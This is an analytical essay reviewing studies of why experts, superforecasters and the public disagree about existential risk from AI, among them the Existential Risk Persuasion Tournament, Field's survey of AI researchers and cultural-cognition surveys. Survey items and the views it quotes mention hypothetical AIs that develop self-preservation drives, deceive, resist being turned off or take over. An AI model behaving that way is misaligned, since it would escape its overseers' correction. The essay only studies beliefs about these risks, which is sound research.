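The experts in each row are different people, which is a problem for this reading of the table. The AI forecasts come from 29 AI specialists, the nuclear forecasts from 14 nuclear specialists, and the pathogen forecasts from at most 14 specialists in biological risk. The first three rows would look the same if every specialist considered only their own subject dangerous and agreed with the superforecasters about everything else.

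To rule that out, we need to know whether the same people gave high figures on every topic. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they did, with predictions "highly correlated across topics", but did not say in its announcement how high the correlation was.

Some of this correlation could come from the difference between the groups, but probably not much. Suppose that half the participants are experts whose forecasts for two risks are eight times the superforecasters', and that within each group, a person's forecast for one risk is unrelated to their forecast for the other. If forecasts within each group have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the correlation across everyone, measured in orders of magnitude, would be only about 0.17. The real spread was wider, with the highest superforecaster estimate for AI about 100 billion times the lowest, which would lower the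 correlation further. A high correlation would therefore have to come mostly from differences between individuals within each group.

That is the best evidence in the tournament for a general difference, but it has two other possible explanations. First, as Karger points out, someone who expects AI to make wars and pandemics more likely will give high figures for all three. Second, people differ in the number they give for anything they consider very unlikely, with some writing 1% and others one in a million. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude when people saw examples of rare events and then gave odds instead of percentages. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought that the tournament's participants were less easily swayed.

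### Where the two groups agreed

Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the superforecasters were more worried than the biorisk experts in one case, giving a 1% chance to a catastrophe caused by a natural pathogen, while the experts gave 0.85%. The groups were also close on catastrophes that people do not cause, such as asteroid strikes, with the superforecasters giving 0.05% and the experts 0.09%.

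*The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, offers the general rule that experts and superforecasters gave similar answers when they could use clear past data, as with global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. Their forecasts differed on events without precedent, namely global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. The rule isn't perfect, since on one question about natural plagues the experts' 8% was still double the superforecasters' 4%.

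The tournament fits an underlying disagreement about evidence better than one about how fragile the world is. If the experts saw the world as more fragile, they should have feared natural plagues and asteroids more than other people did, but they hardly did. Their forecasts differed from other people's mainly on risks with no historical record, as would be expected if they were more willing to trust theory there.

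A third possible explanation is that the experts simply have a lower opinion of technology or of governments, since people would create every danger on which the groups sharply disagreed. The tournament can't show whether the groups disagreed because these risks were human-made or because they were unprecedented, since all its unprecedented risks were human-made. A question about a human-made danger with a long record, such as dam failures or industrial explosions, would have helped.

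The disagreement about nuclear war also had its own cause. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* identifies uncertainty about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might produce, as a major driver. People who share a worldview can still disagree about the effects of smoke. However, it would be a coincidence if separate technical disputes about smoke, viruses and software all left the experts more worried than the superforecasters. Something made the expert sample more worried about each risk, and it may have been the way the organisers recruited the experts.

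### Who took part

About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Existential risk is one of that movement's main concerns, so its members could give higher figures for every danger because they have read the same books. But not all of the experts copied the best-known figures. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over a century at 0.1%, while the tournament's nuclear experts put the chance of extinction alone at 0.55%. However, the nuclear experts may not be the ones who had been to a meetup.

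In the tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A reader of the announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and that openness might determine whether a person accepts arguments about extinction risk. This reader also expected people worried about AI to score higher on neuroticism, which they likened to a general belief that the world is dangerous. They proposed giving everyone a standard personality test and adding a third group of academics who work on unrelated subjects. That design would separate the effects of temperament from those of profession, provided enough of the academics stayed to the end.

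The way the organisers ran the debate may help explain why it changed so few minds, so the participants' failure to converge is weak evidence about their worldviews. *The Extinction Tournament* quotes the superforecaster Peter McCluskey, one of the participants more worried about AI. He thought the organisers had spread the persuasion too thin over the 59 questions, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. His one clear success was with someone who thought an AI could never understand causality. He referred them to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Another participant said they had often changed their beliefs in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread.

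In the peer-reviewed paper *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These believers also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. The researchers argue that this pattern is to be expected of people who look for confirming evidence when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

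The first observation is weak evidence, because someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s has no reason to make extreme forecasts about 2024. On the questions that have since resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. The second observation is harder to dismiss. People who misjudge what others think may have spent their time mainly with people who agree with them, in which case their estimates more likely come from their community than from any general belief.

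### How capable AI becomes, and what follows

A forecast of extinction from AI combines two judgments, how capable AI will become and what will happen if it does. If only artificial general intelligence (AGI) could cause extinction, the forecast is the product of the two:

P(extinction) = P(AGI) × P(extinction given AGI)

Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance, and extinction a 2% chance if AGI arrives, must put the overall risk at 1%. Someone who puts both probabilities at 10% also gets 1%, but would have a quite different argument with a third person who puts the overall risk at 20%.

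The two groups agreed fairly well on the first judgment. Their forecasts of how AI would score on three standard tests by 2030 differed little or not at all, and both thought AGI was likely by 2100, though the experts thought it slightly more likely. They did differ on some dates. The median forecast for when an AI would pass a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to be mistaken for a person, was 2060 among superforecasters and 2045 among experts.

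After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI had become very powerful by 2070. They defined this in two ways. AGI meant that cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or that AI had changed the world as profoundly as that would. Transformative AI meant that world output in some year had exceeded its previous peak by more than 15%.

| Median forecast of extinction | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
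|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI | 2% | 0.225% | 9 |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 5% | 3% | 1.7 |

The first row differs from the main results because it includes only the 78 superforecasters and just over 20 experts who answered the later survey.

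When participants assume that AGI arrives, the ratio between the two groups' forecasts falls from nine to six, so most of their disagreement about this century seems to be about what happens after AGI. Even this drop may not be real, because the later questions asked for the chance of human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it. The forecasts that assumed AGI, 6% and 1%, are the same as the groups' forecasts for extinction from all causes in the main tournament. Some participants may have answered this broader question instead of revising their opinion of AI.

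If fast economic growth is assumed, the ratio falls to three, which removes about half the gap on a logarithmic scale. This matches McCluskey's guess that about half of the disagreement about AI's impact came from disagreement about how powerful it would be. By 2200, the groups are within a factor of about two. This resembles the 2023 project, in which the two sides expected similar amounts of trouble at different times. With so few experts, though, changing a couple of answers could move any of these medians.

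*The Extinction Tournament* points out that no question covered superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. It guesses that superforecasters might give an 80% chance to AGI by 2100 but only a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow if AGI arrived, or 40% overall. It suggests this could explain their lower forecasts of catastrophe even if they aren't especially optimistic about alignment, though not their much lower forecasts of extinction. If so, part of the apparent disagreement about AI's consequences is a further disagreement about how capable AI will become.

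The second judgment, about what would follow from very capable AI, is closer to worldview than the first. It depends on how quickly institutions respond, how well people cooperate and how hard humanity is to wipe out, and people will have opinions about these from other subjects. The tournament's teams often argued that killing nearly everyone is extremely difficult. One team made this argument about bioweapons, reasoning that humanity would survive if a single isolated tribe did.

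As with AI, much of the disagreement about extinction from nuclear war is over whether humanity would survive the catastrophe. The experts thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as the superforecasters did (8% against 4%), but nuclear extinction seven times as likely. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough chance that a nuclear catastrophe would end in extinction, about 7% for the experts and 2% for the superforecasters. The similarity to AI may be the tournament's best evidence that a belief carries over from one subject to another, although the nuclear experts and the AI experts were different people.

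But the line between capability and consequence is not the line between AI-specific belief and worldview. Each judgment draws on both kinds of belief:

| | General belief | AI-specific belief |
|---|---|---|
| How capable AI becomes | People who predict the biggest effects from a technology are usually wrong | Current methods will not produce AGI |
| What follows | It is very hard to kill everyone | Very capable AI will seek power whatever its goal |

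McCluskey heard the first of these general beliefs from skeptics, who remembered that the internet had done less for economic growth than its enthusiasts promised. Two people who share all of these general beliefs can still disagree about AI's consequences if only one of them thinks that alignment is easy. If a study found that people disagree about consequences, researchers would still have to ask which of the reasons for that disagreement apply outside AI.

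### Field's survey of AI experts

Field surveyed people who build or study AI systems to find out why they disagree about AI risk. He emailed 1,090 of them, and 111 (10%) replied. Most of those he wrote to had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. He found most of the safety researchers through the fellowship in Cambridge that funded his survey.

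To decide what to ask, he transcribed 42 interviews in which AI experts had responded to the case for existential risk. He used the language model Claude to extract their main objections, and turned the nine most common into statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

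| Statement, shortened | Agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
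| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

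The column for safety researchers probably describes only seven respondents, since every figure in it is a whole number divided by seven, allowing for rounding.

Field's "controllable tool" cluster includes statements about tools and turning AIs off, along with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated. His "uncontrollable agent" cluster includes statements about self-preservation and researchers' duty to be concerned. People who agreed with one statement in a cluster tended to agree with the others, and those who agreed with the first cluster also wanted AGI sooner. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

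A single belief about software could explain these clusters without a deeper cause. Someone who thinks AIs will have no goals of their own can conclude fairly directly that they won't resist being turned off and that warnings about them are exaggerated. The survey had no item on nuclear power or gene editing. Responses to one might have shown whether that belief comes from something more general.

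The clusters also don't divide the respondents into separate camps. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. Answers about AI welfare were also only weakly related to answers to the other statements, although someone who thinks of an AI as an agent might be expected to care whether it can suffer.

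The closest thing to a worldview in the survey is a distinction that Field borrows from the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. People who take the "engineering" approach reason from the problems of existing systems, while those who take the "philosophy" approach think about the limits of very advanced ones and take thought experiments seriously. People could easily apply either approach to other subjects. Field thinks his two clusters reflect a related divide, but he measured it only through what respondents knew. The more concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning and more about safety theory.

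### Is it just unfamiliarity?

Field's other explanation is that many skeptics have not encountered the arguments. He asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". According to the body of the paper, 21% knew instrumental convergence "well" or "a fair amount". In the abstract, Field wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all. One of his tables puts 63% at "never heard of" or "only heard of", so the remaining 16% or so must have known it a little.

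Of the respondents familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

A correlation of that size leaves most of the disagreement unexplained, and the handful of safety researchers could produce much of the correlation. Seven safety researchers among the 86 respondents best fits Field's breakdown by profession. If those seven rated their familiarity two points above everyone else on a five-point scale, and familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the correlation would be about −0.17 even if familiarity was unrelated to concern among the others.

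Worry about AI could also lead people to learn about safety, since those who are already worried have more reason to read about it. People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, but 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation, which is a large part of what the term means. Some respondents had presumably worked out the idea for themselves or seen it in a film.

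Unfamiliarity with AI risk may still explain the views of a researcher who has never thought about it, but not those of the 2022 superforecasters, who spent months on it, or the 2023 skeptics.

The survey also included a small experiment. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again:

- an account of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook
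- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy's warning about several new technologies
- part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future
- an article from the magazine WIRED about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention AGI or existential risk and served as a baseline

Respondents liked Russell's passage best. They were slightly more concerned after reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the alarming passages did no better than the baseline.

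Field takes this resistance as support for robust worldviews, but the support is weak because only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a shift in opinion only if the shift is at least about one point out of five. Field's comparison of each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive, but five minutes of reading would still have to change opinions a lot to be detected.

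The result also fits poorly with Field's other explanation, that skeptics are unconcerned because they haven't encountered the arguments. If that were true, reading one should have shifted their views at least a little. Field compared the passages with each other rather than comparing how the two clusters reacted to the same passage, which would have been a shared-evidence test. Each passage had 22 readers, so that test would have included about a dozen people from each cluster.

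Some written comments suggest a more general objection. One respondent complained that the passage extrapolated from a graph and wrote that "anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that", adding that if trends predicted the future, investing in the stock market would have made them very rich. This objection applies well beyond AI, and the superforecasters don't share it, since they rely on past trends whenever they can find them. Two people can therefore both doubt that AI is dangerous while disagreeing about whether the past is any guide to the future.

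## Surveys and experiments on the public

Unlike the 2022 tournament and Field's survey, surveys of the public often include a questionnaire about participants' general outlook that doesn't mention AI. They also reach thousands of people, enough to estimate a correlation precisely, and few respondents have a professional reputation to protect.

Many of the questionnaires draw on cultural theory, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky developed to explain why different people fear different dangers. *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature* summarises the theory's two dimensions as how much society should regulate individual behaviour and how far people prefer collectivism to individualism. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues adapted these into two scales. One runs from individualist to communitarian. Individualists think everyone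 should secure their own well-being without help or interference from society, and communitarians disagree. A typical item on this scale is that the government interferes too much in everyday life. The other scale runs from hierarchical to egalitarian, and a typical item is that the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights.

Both scales measure values, and Kahan's theory of "cultural cognition" is that people's values influence how dangerous they think something is. According to *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008), people find it easier to believe that behaviour they admire is beneficial and that behaviour they despise is dangerous. An individualist who likes free markets, for example, will resist the idea that an industry's product is harmful, because accepting it would justify restricting the industry.

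Other scales measure attitudes closer to what participants in the 2023 project argued about. For techno-skepticism, respondents rate statements such as "I am worried about where all this technology is leading". For trust in science, they say whether science can overcome almost any problem or tends to replace old problems with new ones. For institutional trust, they say how much they trust the government or an industry.

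### How well outlook predicts opinions of AI

The most informative survey is by O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*. In spring 2021 they questioned 3,524 American adults, matched to the census on age, gender, ethnicity and region, and 425 master's students who had just finished a course on AI. They used four items each to measure individualism, egalitarianism, techno-skepticism and general aversion to risk. Respondents then gave their opinions of AI on five-point scales.

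To see how much the four values mattered, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the public's answers with and without those values. The figures below are the share of the variation between people that each version explains. Both versions include demographic facts such as age, income and political orientation, and in the last three rows they also include whether the person expects AI to be beneficial.

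| Opinion | Without the four values | With them |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 13% | 27% |
| AI will benefit society | 11% | 26% |
| AI should be used | 46% | 47% |
| AI should be carefully managed | 9% | 24% |
| The government should regulate AI | 8% | 20% |

Adding general outlook to the model roughly doubles the variation it explains in whether people expect AI to be beneficial, though nearly three-quarters remains unexplained. It adds only one percentage point to the variation explained in whether people want AI to be used. This is consistent with values influencing support for AI use through expected benefit, which accounts for most of the variation in support that the model can explain.

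This is roughly a held-fixed test, and the results differ between opinions on using AI and opinions on regulating it. For use, outlook seems to act partly through a belief about AI, which fits the filter claim. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues estimate that about half of the combined influence of values and demographics works through this belief. For regulation, outlook adds 12 points even with expected benefit held fixed, which looks more like the direct claim. But expected benefit was the only belief about AI in the model. The survey also measured familiarity with AI, but the model did not hold it fixed, so some of those 12 points could come from differences in knowledge.

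The model also assumes that values affect opinions of AI and never the reverse. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues argue that AI was not prominent enough in public debate to change anyone's basic values. That argument was reasonable eighteen months before the release of ChatGPT but is less reasonable now. They also acknowledge that a model with different causal relationships could fit the same data.

Techno-skepticism raises a further difficulty, because its survey items overlap with the opinions it is supposed to explain. The items do not name AI, but someone who fears AI and no other technology still has good reason to agree with one of them, "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable".

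### Where the expected pattern fails

In this survey, egalitarians and people who dislike risk were more favourable to AI than other people, although both groups are usually more wary of new technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may see automated systems as a check on unfair human hierarchies. Another possibility is that some people agree with most statements in a questionnaire, which makes scores on unrelated scales rise together. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who agreed with the techno-skeptical items tended to support AI less.

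Political conservatives are another exception. Cultural cognition predicts that people with hierarchical and individualist values, who in the United States are often conservative, will dismiss technological risks. But *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* finds that conservatives are more averse to AI. They were also more hesitant about AI in the 2021 survey, except in predictive policing and autonomous weapons, which they supported more than other people did.

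These exceptions suggest that the effect of a person's outlook depends on how they see AI. An egalitarian who sees it as an impartial judge will react differently from one who sees it as a tool for employers.

Cultural-theory questionnaires may not work everywhere. Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues gave them to people in Arkansas and Seoul, and in Seoul the answers to the hierarchy items were not consistent enough with one another to measure one thing. Any comparison of AI researchers from several countries would have to deal with this problem.

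### Trust, caution and regulation

In a more recent survey, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) questioned 1,330 American adults in May 2024. Concern about AI was associated with gender, trust in science, having used a tool such as ChatGPT, and whether people preferred unrestricted innovation or the precautionary principle, which says that nobody should go ahead with something new until they are reasonably convinced it is safe. The choice between innovation and precaution is similar to the disagreement about default-success and default-failure, because the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that things will go well. However, the principle is a rule about what to do, so a person can think disaster unlikely and still want proof of safety.

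In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support regulating AI, from slowing its development to banning some systems, while those who trusted AI companies or AI itself were less likely to support it.

This is compatible with the 2023 project, in which some skeptics were less worried because they expected people and governments to respond. Someone can trust the government, think the danger is small because the government will deal with it, and support the regulation needed to do so. Support for regulation is therefore a poor substitute for an estimate of risk. Evidence for the skeptics' version of the worldview explanation would have to show that people who trust the government more give lower risk estimates, and policy preferences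 can't show whether they do.

Beliefs about AI also predict policy preferences. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose between packages of regulation. Those who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity preferred safety over innovation more strongly than those who saw it as an opportunity. Respondents who considered AI unpredictable also had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. The findings don't show where these beliefs came from.

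### Extinction is a separate worry

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked about policing, jobs, medicine, self-driving cars, personalised recommendations and weapons, but not about extinction. No published study seems to relate the cultural scales to estimates of extinction risk.

Results about AI in general should not be used to fill this gap. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* describes experiments in which reading about existential risk from AI made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. They remained more worried about immediate harms than about existential risk, both when they judged what AI was capable of and when they judged what was likely.

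Worry about AI in general can change without worry about extinction changing, so a scale that predicts one may not predict the other. A techno-skeptic might think that AI will put people out of work and that talk of extinction is marketing. An enthusiast for technology might expect AI to cure diseases, but also to kill everyone if its makers get alignment wrong. On a question about whether AI's benefits will outweigh its risks, the techno-skeptic would count as worried and the enthusiast might not, even though the enthusiast would give a higher estimate of extinction risk.

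The date of a survey also matters. In 2021, 45% of the American public expected to benefit from AI personally. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Schiff, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) described Americans and Britons as more concerned than optimistic overall. The two findings rest on different questions, but if opinion did become that much more negative in four years, a change in basic values is unlikely to explain it.

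### The nanotechnology experiment

Kahan and colleagues ran a shared-evidence test in December 2006 on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. The topic suited the test because 53% of the public had heard nothing about it and another 28% had heard only a little. The figures here are from the 2008 working paper, and the results also appeared in *Nature Nanotechnology* as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

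Kahan and colleagues gave about 1,500 American adults a short definition of nanotechnology to read. About 350 others read the same definition plus two paragraphs, in random order. One described possible benefits, such as food containers that kill bacteria and new treatments for disease. The other described possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles and invisible devices that could spy on people. Everyone then rated whether the benefits outweighed the risks on a scale from 1 to 4, with higher numbers more favourable. The researchers measured participants' values with 30 items, none of them about nanotechnology.

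| Group | Definition only | With benefits and risks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 | +0.08 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 | −0.09 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

Among people who read only the definition, values made almost no difference. Among those who read both paragraphs, hierarchical individualists were more favourable than egalitarian communitarians by 0.24 points. The overall average was virtually the same in both conditions, so the average alone would have suggested that the information had no effect. A similar split could be hidden in Field's reading experiment, where average opinion also barely changed.

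Kahan and colleagues say the results "strongly confirmed" their hypothesis, which overstates them. A difference of 0.16 is about a twentieth of the scale's range. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and make statistical significance easier to reach. Even so, the divergence between hierarchs and egalitarians was significant only at the lenient 10% level, while the divergence between individualists and communitarians was significant at the usual 5%. Because the two conditions contained different people, the experiment shows that group averages differed but doesn't show that any individual changed their mind.

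The explanation is uncertain too, because both wishful thinking and differences in background beliefs of the kind that Jern and colleagues describe would produce this pattern. The paragraph on risks said that research on the dangers was not yet conclusive. Someone who thinks companies tend to hide hazards could reasonably take this as a warning, and someone who thinks unfounded scares are common could reasonably take it as reassurance. If egalitarians more often believe the first and hierarchs the second, the two groups' views will move apart without either group being irrational.

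*Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* describes a second experiment by the same team, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, on some 1,600 American adults. According to a summary from the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, opposing arguments again divided people when the arguments had no identifiable advocate. The experiment also tested how people react when they think an argument comes from someone who shares their values or from someone who doesn't. Independent replications are hard to find, so the evidence that balanced information divides people over an unfamiliar technology comes mainly from one group of researchers.

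### What familiarity does and does not explain

Kahan and colleagues also asked why people familiar with nanotechnology liked it better. Among those who had heard at least some about it, 81% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 47% of everyone else. (The working paper's text reverses the first figure, but its table is correct.) Many researchers had inferred that the public would like nanotechnology more as it learned more about it.

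The experiment contradicted the idea that learning about nanotechnology makes people favour it. People who knew little about nanotechnology were, on average, no more favourable after reading about it. Those already familiar with it were also less worried than others about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and gay marriage. Knowledge of nanotechnology could hardly explain that, so something else must have made them both relaxed about risks and curious about new science. Individualism was one candidate, since it predicted familiarity even with education, gender and race held fixed.

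Field's survey found the opposite correlation. Experts who knew more about safety research were more worried, but again, their knowledge may not be the cause. The nanotechnology study shows how to check this, by giving the information to people who didn't seek it out and seeing whether their views become like those of people who did.

### An evening at Harvard

The closest equivalent for AI risk is a small study of people who did seek the information out. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the five researchers whose change of mind the 2023 project had asked about. He spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, such as that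 language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the audience's views before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Each person chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them, and 54 stayed in the same range.

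| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised | Same | Lowered | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before. Kestin and Soares find the decline among experts noteworthy but tentative, which overstates the importance of a decline of two people.

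Ordinary updating would produce this pattern, since the experts had already taken the arguments into account. Their stability is not a sign of stubbornness or a different worldview. A newcomer who rose 12 points from 50% treated the evening as evidence that favoured high risk by about 1.6 to 1. That ratio would put the average newcomer between Paul (1.2 to 1) and Dana (4.6 to 1).

Worldview might explain a difference that the average hides. Of the fifteen people who had heard only a little beforehand, nine moved up at least one range after attending the same hour-long session. Perhaps those nine trusted long arguments more. Or perhaps they started near the top of a range, where a small change was enough to move them into the next one, while someone else could go from 42% to 58% without changing their answer. The surveys had five questions between them, about the probability, confidence in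 it, whether reducing the risk should be a global priority, the person's occupation, and their familiarity with the arguments. None measured worldview. A few questions about it at the start would have made this a small shared-evidence test.

The newcomers at Harvard all moved in one direction or did not change their views, while the readers of the nanotechnology paragraphs divided. This difference does not show that AI risk is less divisive, because the Harvard event presented the case for danger in the words of its best-known advocates to an audience that had chosen to come. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. People with such similar opinions may also have had similar outlooks, which would have hidden even a strong effect of outlook.

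The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being asked the same question twice in a room full of worried people. One of the two researchers was also the speaker. People rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, when someone persuaded by a surprising argument might conclude that they had known less than they thought.

### From the public to specialists

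The factors that predict a layperson's quick answer may not explain why two specialists still disagree after years of argument. Most people in these surveys had little or no opinion about instrumental convergence or scalable oversight, so when asked about AI, they had to answer from their feelings about technology, business and government. Kahan and colleagues explain cultural cognition in the same way, saying that people rely on their values because they lack the time and expertise that specialists have had to evaluate technical evidence.

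But expertise does not necessarily remove the influence of values. In the nanotechnology experiment, values mattered more among people who had more information, though that information was only two paragraphs long. And when O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared the master's students with the public, each value generally pushed opinions of AI in the same direction in both groups. The students knew far more about AI than the public, but few worked directly on it, and they had less expertise than someone who has spent ten years studying whether AI will kill everyone.

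These scales also may not separate the two camps, because a trait can explain a disagreement only if the people who disagree differ in it. The students were about half a standard deviation less techno-skeptical than the public, and many of the people most worried about extinction are programmers with a similar background. If worried and unworried researchers are equally comfortable with technology, techno-skepticism would explain none of the disagreement between them, even if it predicts opinion across the whole population.

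The scales in these surveys also don't cover the beliefs that seemed to divide the 2023 participants, such as those about how fast past technologies spread or how often a persuasive chain of reasoning turns out to be wrong.

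## What the disputants say divides them

People who argue about AI professionally have their own theories of why their opponents disagree, and several trace the dispute to something wider than AI. These theories are partisan, but the people who offer them have also written about other subjects, so readers can check whether the outlook they describe appears there too.

### Fear of change

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks most fear of AI is fear of the future. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he says that in four decades around futurists he has found most people vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes a distant one in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. He says they can usually dismiss the description as science fiction, but ChatGPT made that harder.

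Hanson argues that even without AI, our descendants would not share our values. Human cultures are very flexible and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If it does, our human descendants will soon have very different values from ours, and more power than we have.

He compares this with the scenario that AI safety researchers fear most, in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. In his view, the main differences from the ordinary future are that the descendants are made of metal, the change is faster, and one AI is less likely than a whole world to respect the property of obsolete humans. He thinks the public has reacted this way before. Fifty years ago people vividly imagined a future of nuclear energy and in effect voted against it, and later did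 something similar with human genetic engineering.

If this explanation is right, people who fear AI should also tend to oppose other large changes. At least some don't. One reader replied to Hanson that he and his friends very much welcome new technology in general, but fear superhuman AI because humans have wiped out many less intelligent species.

In a YouGov survey of 20,810 American adults that Hanson cites elsewhere, 46% were somewhat or very concerned about AI ending the human race. Younger people seemed more concerned than older ones. If older people like change less, fear of change would predict the opposite, so this survey also gives little support to Hanson's case.

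After recording conversations with people on all sides, Hanson proposed a more specific explanation in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*. He thinks the single factor that best explains the disagreement is how far people "other" AIs, meaning how strongly they side with humans against machines. People who are partial to their own race or country tend to think badly of outsiders and to exaggerate what the members of each group have in common, and Hanson thinks the same happens with AI. He made a similar charge in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023), writing that some people "recoil from the very idea of a metal mind".

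Hanson's evidence for partiality toward humans is that certain opinions tend to go together. People who side with humans expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at conspiring with one another. They also expect human values to change slowly, and they think goodwill keeps the peace between people, whereas Hanson credits law and competition. He says these correlations would be hard to explain without partiality.

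The opinions about AI are easy to explain without a deeper difference in worldview. Someone who has concluded that AIs will have alien goals has good reason to expect deception and to side with humans. The opinions about human values and about what keeps the peace don't concern AI, so if they do predict worry about AI, that would be good evidence for the worldview explanation. But Hanson is reporting an impression from conversations, not a count. Two extra questions in a survey would test whether his impression is right.

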